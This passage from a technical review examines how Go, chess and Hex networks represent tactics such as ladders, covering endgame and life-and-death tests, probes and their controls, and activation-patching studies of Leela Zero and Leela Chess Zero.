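| 371 simplified puzzles | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The choice of positions affects the error rates in this table more than anything else does. The same strong network is wrong on 42 percent of one set of positions and 0.4 percent of another. The hard puzzles have only one or two correct moves, while many of the easier positions have between four and ten, so a program can find a correct move there with little analysis. A single error rate for "endgames" would therefore mean little, and so would one from a ladder test such as ELF OpenGo's 100 positions.

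Husna and Müller then looked at positions in which the solver could identify one move as the most valuable, meaning that it improves the position more than any other. Without search, the strong network found a winning move in all 345 such positions among the simplified puzzles, but it found the most valuable move in only 72.8 percent of them. A search of 100 playouts raised this to 73.8 percent. If several moves win, a program that aims to win has little reason to prefer the most valuable one. The network could therefore score perfectly on winning moves without having learned to compare the sizes of the fights, which a human expert would say is the point of the puzzles.

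When KataGo lost half a point, it often chose a simple capture over a slightly bigger move, and it had trouble with long corridors of territory worth nearly the same. The weak network improved steadily with larger searches but still solved only about 60 percent of the hard puzzles at 102,400 playouts. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the search grew.

Two puzzles show how that can happen. In one, the only winning move was K1. KataGo's estimate for K1 rose during the search and then dropped, and after 25,600 playouts nearly all of the search went to F11, a losing move. In the other, KataGo switched to a winning move after 1,600 playouts, so a test stopped there would have counted as a success, but the program later abandoned that move for a losing one. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout. Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo couldn't distinguish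 winning from losing moves in this puzzle at all, so the correct answer at 1,600 playouts was luck.

KataGo also played out the positions against the solver, with 500 playouts per move. It kept its win in 90.8 percent of the matches that began from the perfect-game positions. This is lower than its success rate on single moves in the same set, as expected, because one mistake at any point can lose the match.

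Chess has even more positions with known exact answers, because tablebases give the result of every endgame with up to seven pieces. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) tested Leela Chess Zero against these tablebases. According to Husna and Müller, this study also found positions in which the network alone chose the right move but a small search replaced it with a wrong one. Testing a network together with search can therefore underestimate what the network has learned, as well as overestimate it.

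### Proved life-and-death problems

In a life-and-death problem, a player tries to save a group from capture. These problems resemble ladders more than endgame puzzles do, because the result depends on whether particular stones survive. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025), Shih, Wu and colleagues analysed problems from a well-known dictionary by the professional Cho Chikun. Their solver combines a neural network with a search that continues until it has proved that the group lives. It also identifies which part of the board the proof depends on, so it can ignore moves elsewhere.

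The best version solved 83 of 106 problems within a limit of five minutes each, in which it could search about 200,000 positions. The 22 percent left unsolved is the failure rate of the whole solver under that time limit. Shih and colleagues don't report how often the network alone was wrong. They had an amateur 6-dan player pick seven of the solved problems for close study because they were unusual in some way, so the mistakes in them can't be used to estimate the network's error rate.

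The network was small, with 5 blocks of 64 channels, and had trained only on life-and-death problems. Its worst mistakes came in shapes where a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back in the space those stones occupied. In one such problem Black can live, but after a key move the network's value for White was 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1, close to certainty. In another, White can live by sacrificing three stones, but after White's correct first move the network's value for Black was 0.99. The search eventually lowered that value to −0.95.

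Shih and colleagues suggest that these shapes were too rare in the training data. This is plausible and resembles the explanation for long ladders, but they didn't test it by retraining the network with more examples. Whatever the cause, a network can be almost certain and wrong about a fight in one corner, well within the reach of its convolutions, so distance isn't the only thing that makes a tactic hard.

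The policy and value networks can also disagree. In the problem with the three-stone sacrifice, the policy network ranked a later key move second, with a probability of 11 percent, even though the value network had rated White's position as hopeless. Testing only the value would have missed this sign of the right idea.

In two of the seven problems, the solver's answer differed from the book's. One was a sound alternative that the book doesn't mention. The other saves the group but keeps less territory, and the book counts it as a failure. The solver's only goal was survival, so this answer was correct for that goal, but a person marking it against the book would have recorded a tactical error.

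### Pairs of positions, labels and moves

A correct move on one board is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, because the network may play that move out of fixed habit. Habit is much less likely to produce correct answers on two boards that differ by a single stone, if that stone changes the answer. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 such pairs from professional games, which is Uberdude's idea on a large scale, though for a simpler tactic. In the first board of each pair, a certain move gives atari. In the second, one stone is in a different place, so the threatened group has an extra liberty and the same move is no longer atari. KataGo's evaluations confirmed that the move was good on the first board and bad on the second.

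Chen and colleagues tested LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words, rather than a network of the AlphaGo Zero kind. They trained it further to name the tactical term for a move and estimate the chance of winning after it. Its results can't be applied to Leela Zero, but they show how much the scoring method matters. LoGos recognised the atari on the first board in 72.7 percent of pairs, but got both boards right in only 14.6 percent. In 84 percent of pairs it gave the same answer for both boards, so the stone that determined the correct answer usually made no difference to its response.

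The model's accuracy in recognising a real atari was also lower for larger groups, falling from 69.8 percent for groups of two stones to 58.0 percent for groups of five or more, even though the definition of atari doesn't depend on size. This suggests a weakness in applying the definition, but it doesn't rule out that the model has something like the concept for small groups, since someone who understands atari may also miscount a large group.

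Because LoGos produces both a term and an estimate for a move, Chen and colleagues could compare the two. They counted a preference only when the estimates for two moves fell on opposite sides of 50 percent, which happened in about a tenth of cases. On boards where the move is not atari, LoGos preferred it to the better alternative 91 percent of the time if it had labeled the move atari, and 50 percent of the time if it hadn't. The wrong label may have led to the wrong preference, or both may have come from the same misreading of the board, and the outputs alone don't show which.

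## Reading tactical concepts from a network's activations

A network's moves show its final output, but not which features of the position it detected while computing that output. If a network proposes starting a ladder whether or not the ladder works, it may have failed to detect the ladder breaker, or it may have detected the breaker but let it influence the move too little. To tell these apart, researchers examine the activations, which are the numbers in the channels after each layer.

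### How a probe works

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a concept as a rule that assigns every position, or part of one, to a class. For example, ordinary code can classify positions by whether the defender escapes a ladder. To probe a trained network for this concept, a researcher labels many positions with the code, runs the network on them and records the activations after a given layer. The researcher then fits a probe to predict the labels from the activations and scores it on other positions.

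Most probes are linear. From the activations z₁ to zₙ, a linear probe computes

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

and answers yes if s is above zero. Fitting adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. If a network contained the r channel described earlier, which is 1 where a defending stone comes first along the diagonal, a probe for ladders from one fixed point would need only a single non-zero weight.

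Researchers keep probes simple because the stones on the board already determine the ladder's outcome, so a powerful enough classifier could work it out from the raw board alone. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* points out, a layer can't add information that the input lacks, but it can make the input's information easier to extract. A probe therefore measures how much of the computation the network has done, provided the probe can't do that computation itself.

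Even a linear probe on the raw board can sometimes predict most ladder outcomes. If every ladder in a test starts from the same point and runs in the same direction, the probe can give a positive weight to each point on the path where a defending stone might stand. It will then be right unless an attacking stone comes first on the path or something unusual happens. This method fails if the ladders start all over the board, because a stone that breaks one ladder is irrelevant to another.

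Linear probes can also miss information that is present in the activations. The best-known example is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes for the contents of each square had high error rates, while probes with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent. Linear probes later succeeded too, but *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) explains that they did so only after the labels were changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs". Converting between the two labellings requires only knowing whose turn it is, but a weighted sum can't do it. A ladder probe could fail in the same way if it were trained to predict whether Black escapes and the network represented whether the player to move escapes.

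### What to compare a probe with

A probe's 90 percent accuracy may not be due to the network's training. An untrained network already computes thousands of random combinations of neighbouring stones, and a probe can pick out the useful ones. Researchers therefore also fit the same kind of probe under conditions where training can't have contributed to its accuracy.

| Control | What changes | What a high score would mean |
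|---|---|---|
| Raw board | The probe reads the input planes | The concept was easy to read before the first layer |
| Random network | The probe reads an untrained copy of the network | Training wasn't needed to make the concept readable |
| Shuffled board | Every point moves to a random new place, the same one on every board | The probe can learn the pattern without the network's knowledge of the game |
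| Random labels | Random numbers replace the concept | The probe can separate positions by arbitrary differences |

In their study of Hex, Lovering and colleagues report selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy minus that of a second probe fitted to the network's activations on shuffled boards. Two of their nine concepts involve Hex ladders. In one, the attacker already has a piece further along the edge and breaks through by reaching it, so this piece decides the ladder much as a breaker does in Go.

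Probes detected both ladder concepts easily, but selectivity was low because probes on shuffled boards also did well. Without this control, readers could have mistaken ladders for concepts the program had learned especially well.

### Four board patterns in two Go networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) probed two Go networks in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu, just below dan level, on an online server. The other, a published ELF OpenGo network, had learned from self-play. They used positions from 9,524 games that volunteer reviewers had commented on move by move.

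The study fitted a separate linear probe to each layer, counting the raw board as layer 0, and kept the best layer's score. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random position with the feature above a random position without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. (Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve.)

Some of the probes predicted which Go terms a reviewer would use in a comment. Others predicted four patterns that code can find on the board: cuts, eyes, walls and ladders. The probes predicted the patterns much better, with average scores of 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms. The word "atari" scored only 0.69 and 0.73, although an atari is easy to compute. Reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see, so even a perfect record of every atari would predict the comments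 badly.

Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns in both networks. Tomlin and colleagues connect this with Go programs' known trouble with ladders and mention that their imitation network often misplayed them.

Their ladder label doesn't support that connection. It marks a point that is a group's last liberty if playing there would give the group exactly two liberties, leaving out trivial cases along the edge. The label therefore marks the defender's moves that start or continue a ladder, regardless of who wins it. On the 7 by 7 board shown earlier, White's first extension, to D3, is marked with or without the breaker at F6. The breaker affects the label only at White's fifth extension, to F5, which connects to it and gives the group three liberties. The label also covers many ordinary escapes from atari that no player would call a ladder.

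A network can get this label right by counting one group's liberties, without information from the far side of the board. So the low scores may reflect the difficulty of combining the liberty counts from before and after the move, whereas recognizing a wall only requires finding four stones in a row.

A more informative result is that ladders were easier to read from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, even though only the imitation network received stones sorted by their number of liberties as part of its input. This suggests that ELF OpenGo had learned from self-play to compute at least the local facts a ladder depends on. However, the two networks also differ in playing strength and design, and Tomlin and colleagues report a comparison with a random network for the terms in comments but not for the four patterns.

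### A ladder probe that asks who wins

Ju and colleagues probed their two 10-block networks for the outcome of a ladder. They collected 1,655,000 ladders from human games on the Tygem server (an appendix gives 1,665,000), one from each game, at the point where the ladder began. The defender could escape in exactly half of them. They froze each network, attached a new output called a ladder head, and trained only this head to produce 1 for an escape and −1 for a capture. They tested it on another 166,500 ladders.

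One of the networks is purely convolutional. The other, ResTNet, has three transformer blocks. Before each block, it rearranges the board into a list of 361 entries, one per point, each containing 256 numbers. Each entry then receives a weighted sum of values from all the entries, with weights that depend on the entries' contents and relative positions.

The network had ten blocks, and the fourth, seventh and tenth were transformer blocks. Convolutional layers process local shapes before the fourth block, and the six blocks after it can use the information it brings in from distant points. Ju and colleagues chose this arrangement after trying eleven six-block networks on a 9 by 9 board. Against a set of KataGo networks, the program won 60.8 percent of its games when the third and sixth blocks were transformer blocks, 54.6 percent when none were, and 43.9 percent when the first and last were.

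The accuracies given earlier are the ladder heads' scores, rounded from 59.15 percent for the convolutional network and 80.01 percent for ResTNet. With so many test ladders, sampling error is only about 0.2 points. The first figure is still easy to misread, because Ju and colleagues count any output between −0.5 and 0.5 as "unknown" and therefore wrong. Outputs above 0.5 count as "escape" and those below −0.5 as "capture".

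A head trained to minimise squared error would score 0 percent, not 50 percent, if it had learned nothing. With no information and equal numbers of escapes and captures, its best output is 0 every time. A head that picked 1 or −1 at random would score 50 percent.

A rough calculation suggests that the convolutional network's head would score about 70 percent or more, instead of 59.15 percent, if it had to choose a side for every ladder. This assumes that the outputs are calibrated, so that the defender escapes in half of the ladders with an output of 0 and in three quarters of those with an output of 0.5. Definite answers are then right at least 75 percent of the time, so the head can have given them for at most 79 percent of the ladders (59.15 divided by 0.75). That leaves at least 21 percent unknown, and the head would get at least half of these right if it had to choose. ResTNet's score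 would also rise, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much. Part of the gap between the networks may therefore be a difference in confidence.

Ju and colleagues report no control for the ladder head, such as the same head trained on the raw board or on a random network. Equal numbers of escapes and captures don't rule out shortcuts. If broken ladders tended to come from fuller boards, for example, a head could beat guessing by estimating the number of stones. The comparison between the networks is more reliable than either score, since both heads were trained on the same ladders and could have used the same shortcuts.

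The head also takes its input only from the network's last block. A convolutional network could detect a ladder breaker in its middle blocks, use the result there and lose it before the last block. A low score from the head therefore doesn't show that the network never detected the breaker. Finding out would require a separate probe for each block.

Ju and colleagues say their result agrees with ELF OpenGo's difficulties. But ELF OpenGo learned from self-play, while their two networks learned from human games, which Wu suspected contain too few ladder mistakes. The 59 percent score may be due as much to the training games as to convolution, and a self-play network of the same design could score differently. ResTNet learned from the same human games, though, and its head did much better (it also judged cyclic groups better), so the games can't fully explain the score.

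### Probes and behaviour in chess and Hex

The most detailed record for a self-play network comes from chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* fitted linear probes to each of the network's 20 blocks at many stages of training, usually on 100,000 positions from human games, and tested them on 30,000 others. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers, but a penalty forced most of each probe's weights to zero, so a probe could use only a small part of a block's output. The probed concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 others, such as forks and pins. The controls were probes fitted to the network's input and probes trained to predict random numbers.

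The study found many concepts easier to read from the network's activations than from its input. One of these is a tactical concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The accuracy of predicting it from the activations rose with depth throughout the network, and the study concludes that the network looks at least one move ahead without search. That is very short compared with a whole-board ladder, which takes about sixty moves, but the network did have to account for a move the opponent might make.

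Other concepts became harder to read in later blocks. Stockfish's score for threats, for example, was easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read later. The network may use such information in further calculations and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If ladder information behaves the same way, relying on a head at the end of the network will underestimate it.

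A probe's mistakes can be informative too. The study examined the positions in which a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where it rated White too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search will find them. The probe had apparently picked up a tactic that its label left out.

To connect concepts with the network's output, the study also predicted the value network's evaluations from a list of human concepts. The difference in material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. But a probe could read each player's piece count from the start, thousands of steps before it had much influence on the evaluations, because the input planes practically contain it.

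The Hex study compared probes with play more directly, using the behavioural tests described earlier. For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept. Half contained the pattern together with random enemy pieces, and the other half contained the same number of pieces but with the pattern's pieces scattered.

Probes could detect the ladder concepts almost from the start of training, but the program passed few behavioural tests for them until about halfway through. For most other concepts, play improved before probe accuracy did, partly because search was helping the program play.

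A program's behaviour can also mislead us about what its network has learned. A dead cell in Hex is one that can't affect the result, whoever fills it. At the end of training, the program still wasted moves on such cells in a quarter of the tests. The network may not have learned the concept properly, since probes also read it less well than the others. Alternatively, the program might fill a dead cell even if its network had recorded that the cell was useless, because training rewards it for winning but not for winning quickly. In one position that it had already won, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

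Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the program misplays the same boards on which a probe fails. Any ladder study could easily add this check. If a probe detects a ladder breaker on one board but misses one on another, a network that relies on the same information should avoid the ladder on the first board and start it on the second.

### Unfamiliar positions and features without labels

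A probe can also test whether a network's representation of a concept carries over to new kinds of position. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this on a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six strategic concepts on standard chess positions, then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Accuracy for knight outposts, which are well-protected squares for a knight, fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85 percent in the early layers to 50–65 percent in layer 15.

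Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way, but their results have milder possible explanations. A probe fitted to standard chess may rely on features that accompany outposts only in standard chess, in which case the probe fails to generalise and the network may not be at fault. Their most flexible type of probe did much worse than the simple ones even on standard chess (62.3 percent for outposts), which is a common sign that a probe was fitted to too few positions. Threats also became harder to detect in AlphaZero's deeper layers, probably because the network had already used that information.

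The same problem would arise if someone trained a ladder probe on short ladders and tested it on long ones. If the probe worked, that would be good evidence that the network represents all ladders in the same way, but if it failed, it would be unclear whether the network or the probe had specialised in short ones.

All these probes test for concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes how it learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the positions in which it is most active.

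Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to Leela Chess Zero in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. After interpreting a feature, they wrote a rule for it and used code to check the rule on many positions. They measured precision, the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, the share of the rule's cases in which the feature is active.

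| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Check that wins a rook or queen behind the king | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Checkmate threat by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

One feature nearly matches the human concept of a simple capture, but the features for the two harder tactics miss about nine cases in ten. Lin and colleagues attribute this low recall to splitting, in which several features each cover part of a concept. They may be right, but a network that had memorised only certain kinds of mating threat would produce the same figures. Distinguishing the two explanations would require finding the other features and checking whether together they cover the remaining cases. The same ambiguity would arise in Go if a feature responded to a tenth of all broken ladders.

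Some features may have no human name. In a thesis on a transformer trained on a game, Zhang (2026) turned sparse features into readable rules. A single decision tree fully explained more than 70 percent of the features, but 13 to 20 percent had no adequate description in the vocabulary Zhang had prepared. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers checked unnamed concepts in AlphaZero by keeping only those they could teach to another program, then testing whether four leading grandmasters could learn them from examples.

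### Readable information that doesn't decide the move

The main objection to probes is that a network may contain information without ever using it. This is a practical concern for ladders, because Wu's network sometimes misplayed them even when it was given the outcome as an input.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that the same can happen with a tactic that a network works out for itself. They tested the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer, on puzzles with one clearly best move. To see which move each layer ranked highest, they passed its activations straight to the policy output. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles.

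A middle layer might sometimes find the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues also probed for the player's *next* move in the solution. The probes found it in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of puzzles the network solved. Probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of this gap comes from the positions themselves. The network had apparently computed the continuation in most of the forgotten puzzles, even though it got them wrong.

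The network also used this information. In one puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues removed a single connection that carried information about the later move back to the first one, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. The look-ahead favoured the correct move, but other influences in the network outweighed it. In their general set of puzzles, 57 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the solved ones, and the late layers generally shifted towards safe moves. When the researchers altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of a separate set of forgotten puzzles.

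When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its playouts on the correct move, so the training target did not cause the errors. The preference for safety presumably helps in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

A network may completely ignore information in its activations, as AlphaZero's value network seems to have done with piece counts early in training, or it may use the information while other learned patterns have more influence on its output. A probe gives the same result in both cases. Patching activations from one position into another can distinguish them by showing whether the output responds to the information at all.

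Leela Zero's mid-sized networks, which started a broken ladder in xela's test, could be an example of either, or they may not have detected the breaker at all. A good first check would be to read out the preferred move after each block, as Sandmann and colleagues did in chess. If the preferred move in the 20-block network switched away from the ladder at a middle block and back to it at a later one, the network would have detected the breaker, but later blocks would have overridden that result.

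## Changing activations to find what the network uses

Researchers have to change a network's activations to find out whether it uses the information that a probe can read. Haoxing Du did this in 2023 as an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described the results in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. Du studied Leela Zero's strongest network, which has 40 blocks of 256 channels. KataGo was probably stronger by then, but its network receives hand-coded information about which ladders work, so it has less to learn.

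### Fifty pairs of boards

Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contain the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but one also has a white stone on the ladder's future path, which breaks the ladder. The positions of the ladder and the breaker vary from pair to pair. For each board, Du recorded the probability that the policy network, without search, assigned to the move that continues the ladder.

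This probability averaged 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one, so the breaker made the ladder move about 12 times less probable on average. Du averaged the logarithms of the probabilities (giving −0.925 and −3.375) and converted back, which gives low values more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, probabilities of 90 and 10 percent would average 30 percent instead of 50.

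xela had found a larger change in a 40-block network, from 97 to 3 percent, but only on one pair of boards, which differed in several stones. Du's boards differ in a single stone, and with 50 pairs the result can't come from one familiar opening. The 39.7 percent doesn't mean that the network doubted the working ladders, because other moves elsewhere on the board may also have been attractive.

### Copying activations from one board to the other

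Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one board with its activations on another. Du ran the network on the board with the breaker and stored the activations. Du then ran it on the board without the breaker, replaced some of the activations with the stored ones, and let the later layers run on the result. All the other activations at that stage still come from a board on which the ladder works. If the ladder move becomes much less probable, the copied activations must carry information about the breaker that influences the move.

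Du measured the effect of each patch as a percentage:

score = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker)).

Each p is the probability the network assigns to the ladder move. A score of 0 percent means the patch did not change that probability. A score of 100 percent means the patch changed it as much as placing the breaker on the board would.

Patching a single channel is informative only if the network keeps related information together in one channel, which Du found Leela Zero mostly does. Residual blocks only adjust their input, so information tends to stay in the same channel and at the same point on the board from block to block. Some channels store the positions of one player's stones throughout the network, and channel 166 resembles the final move probabilities.

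### A channel for ladder breakers

One channel stood out. When Du copied channel 118 in the first five blocks, which Du calls layers 0 to 4, the score was 79.9 percent. The resulting log probability is

−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88,

which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6 percent. The patch changes 1,805 numbers (one for each of the 361 points in each of five blocks) out of about 3.7 million in the outputs of all 40 blocks. The table converts Du's other scores in the same way.

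| Activations copied from the board with the breaker | Score | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, first five blocks | 15.7% | 27% |
| Channel 118, first five blocks | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Channel 244 had the second-largest effect of any channel patched this way, so channel 118 had a far larger effect than any other. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the network uses its representation of the breaker, at least on boards like these. When the board has no breaker, patching a trace of one into a single channel is enough to make the network mostly reject a working ladder.

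Du's patches all went from the board with the breaker to the one without, so they show that channel 118 is nearly sufficient but not that it is necessary. Testing whether it is necessary would require the opposite patch, which copies the channel from the board without the breaker to the one with it. The network would depend on channel 118 to detect the breaker if this patch made it start the broken ladder, but would have another way to detect the breaker if it still avoided the ladder.

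The score also depends on the scale. Measured in ordinary probabilities, channel 118 accounts for about 94 percent of the difference between the boards, and channel 244 for about 35 percent instead of 15.7. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models, warns that patching results depend on the input pairs chosen, the size of the patch and the measure of behaviour. The 79.9 percent figure therefore has no special meaning on its own, although channel 118 is far ahead on either scale.

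The scores are also not shares of a fixed total. A commenter on Du's post pointed out that if some parts of a network have negative effects, the positive ones can add up to more than 100 percent. Du did find late blocks that work against the general effect, which may keep the network from becoming overconfident. If two channels carry the same information, patching both would have little more effect than patching one.

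### Why the signal appears so early

Du used path patching, a finer version of the method, to find the early blocks. Where an ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it, a path patch changes only what one part of the network passes to another, or directly to the output. Blocks before about the tenth had almost no direct effect on the ladder move, but the first five had a very large total effect. Those five must act through later blocks, which use their results to choose a move.

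The convolutions limit how fast information about the breaker can spread across the board. By the reach formula from earlier, it travels up to 9 points in four blocks and 11 in five. On one of Du's boards, it needs at least four blocks to reach the point where Black would continue the ladder. By the fifth block, channel 118 looks drastically different depending on whether the breaker is there. The network therefore detects the breaker almost as soon as the receptive field allows.

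The network takes much longer to settle on a move. Du passed the activations after each block straight to the policy output, as Sandmann and colleagues later did in chess. On two example boards, the best moves stood out after about ten blocks, but on 50 boards from real games, the output didn't closely resemble the final one until after about block 30.

Five blocks can't carry information 15 lines, so channel 118 can't yet contain any sign at the ladder's start of a breaker that far away. It could contain one further along the path, and later blocks could carry that signal to the start. Du copied the channel over the whole board, so the patch would include such a signal. The 79.9 percent is an average over all pairs, and a breakdown by distance would show whether the channel matters as much for distant breakers as for near ones.

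### Path detection fits best

The timing rules out the simplest kind of simulation, in which each layer plays out one atari and its reply. A breaker that takes four blocks to have an effect is eight or nine points away. The attacker gives about two ataris for each diagonal step, so the running stones would connect to the breaker after about 15 ataris. The input convolution and the first five blocks contain only 11 convolutional layers, which is too few to play out the whole chase.

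The network could play several exchanges at once, as the shortcuts found in transformers do, so timing alone doesn't exclude simulation. But Du also moved one black stone to remove the ladder. The network's move probabilities changed completely, while channel 118 looked almost the same. If the channel held the result of a simulated chase, it should have changed when the ladder was removed.

This result is expected if the channel detects paths, though Du presents it as a limitation because it means that channel 118 isn't a ladder detector. The r channel described earlier records whether a defending stone comes first along a diagonal at every empty point, whether or not a ladder starts there. Other parts of the network would then have to recognise the ladder and combine that with the channel's output. This is efficient because the same channel can be used for ladders with many different starting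 shapes.

Du had hoped to find signs of search inside the network, and some channels seemed to simulate the ladder. But patching them showed that they didn't matter for the ladder move, and Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a similar reason not to rely on appearances. In the language model studied, reinforcement learning reorganised how the middle layers represented turns in a game, but interventions showed that this change didn't by itself determine the move.

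Path detection is therefore the best explanation for how the network notices a simple breaker. The network's version may well be cruder than the r channel, which also accounts for attacking stones that block the diagonal. One could test this by putting a black stone on the path in front of the white one and checking whether channel 118 still signals a breaker. Moving the white stone gradually off the path, as Uberdude suggested, would show how precisely the channel follows the path. Du's breakers were single stones on the ladder's path, so the network may use other methods for ladders that turn a corner or depend on capturing an attacking stone.

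### What remains unexplained

The boards had only two starting lengths (the number of stones already in the ladder when Black has to decide). Du chose these because the network was much worse at judging ladders that had started with fewer or more stones. Path detection alone doesn't explain this, because the stones already played are behind the running group and don't affect whether there is a breaker ahead.

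Du's explanation for the longer starts is that players almost never play ladders out, so the network saw few examples. It may recognise only the common starting shapes as ladders, even if its detector for breakers works everywhere. It would then be detecting the path ahead of the running stones but using something closer to memory for what lies behind them. The pattern that xela noticed in self-play is another possible cause, since a long start may suggest that the ladder doesn't work. Patching channel 118 on these harder boards could help decide between the explanations. If the channel still responded to the breaker there, the problem would lie in how later blocks use its output.

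Most of the detailed results concern ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. The network judges ladders about equally well in all four directions, but it has a separate mechanism for each. According to Du, a project by Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman found similar channels for the other three directions, which appear equally early and also have large effects.

Du found another clear example of asymmetry in how the network decides whether to pass. The weights of the policy output showed that the network stores information about passing mainly along the top edge of the board, and that the third row from the bottom also has some influence. Du therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass if the moves it rated highest were in that row. Among four rotated copies of a board, the probability of passing was two to three times as high for the copy that met this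 condition as for the others. The copies are equivalent in Go, so without the weights there would have been no reason to expect a difference.

Du also tried to trace where the information in channel 118 comes from and found 154 block-channel pairs that seemed important (41 in the first block, 58 in the second, 37 in the third and 18 in the fourth). Together, they had a score of only 31.5 percent, which would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 to about 18 percent. That is about two fifths of the effect of channel 118, even though the 154 pairs make up 15 percent of the pairs in the first four blocks.

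A hand-written path detector needs only a few channels. The trained network uses many more, and the tracing missed more than half of the effect. The network may have learned a general rule for following a diagonal but stored it across more channels than necessary, or it may have learned separate detectors for breakers at different distances that all feed into channel 118. Separate detectors would be closer to memorization and would fit Facebook AI's suspicion that each ladder length takes extra training. Comparing the channels that matter for a breaker five points away with those that matter for one nine points away would help distinguish the two possibilities.

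The role of the rest of the network is even less clear. In an initial experiment, Du patched each of the 256 channels and found that 104 of them had an effect of less than 1 percent. Du took this to mean that a major part of the network isn't involved in judging ladders, but the other 152 channels had larger effects. Du decided that mapping all 10,240 combinations of the 40 blocks and 256 channels would take too much computing and produce a map too large to understand.

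### Other work on Go networks

Du suggested applying the same methods to earlier and smaller versions of Leela Zero to find out when the network learned to judge ladders. This would be especially useful for the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks that started the broken ladder in xela's test, because patching could show whether they failed to detect the breaker or detected it but didn't use it.

No such study seems to have followed. Ju and colleagues probed their networks for ladder results but didn't change the activations. Other recent work on Go mostly looks for patterns on the board. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) searches for patterns that distinguish 100,000 winning positions from 100,000 losing ones, taken from games between players of at least 7 dan. KataGo labels the positions as winning or losing, so the patterns may reflect its evaluations, but they don't show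 what its network responds to.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) removes different combinations of stones from a board, runs KataGo's value network on each version, and calculates which groups of stones affect the result jointly. The method should detect a ladder and its breaker, since neither has the same effect without the other. But most of the combinations it found involved many stones, which makes them hard to interpret. KataGo's inputs also include ladder planes computed by a hand-written ladder reader, so a joint effect of the ladder and the breaker could come from that reader.

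### Future moves inside a chess network

Chess researchers have found better evidence that a network can take future moves into account without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the Leela Chess Zero policy network that Sandmann and colleagues later tested. The network plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess server Lichess even when it chooses every move in a single pass. Each of the 64 squares has its own set of activations in every layer, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time.

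In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless one sees the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 that influences its decision to play on g6.

The choice of positions mattered because a network can solve many puzzles by general judgement. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of the network could also solve. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, because it may not represent their solutions at all. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent.

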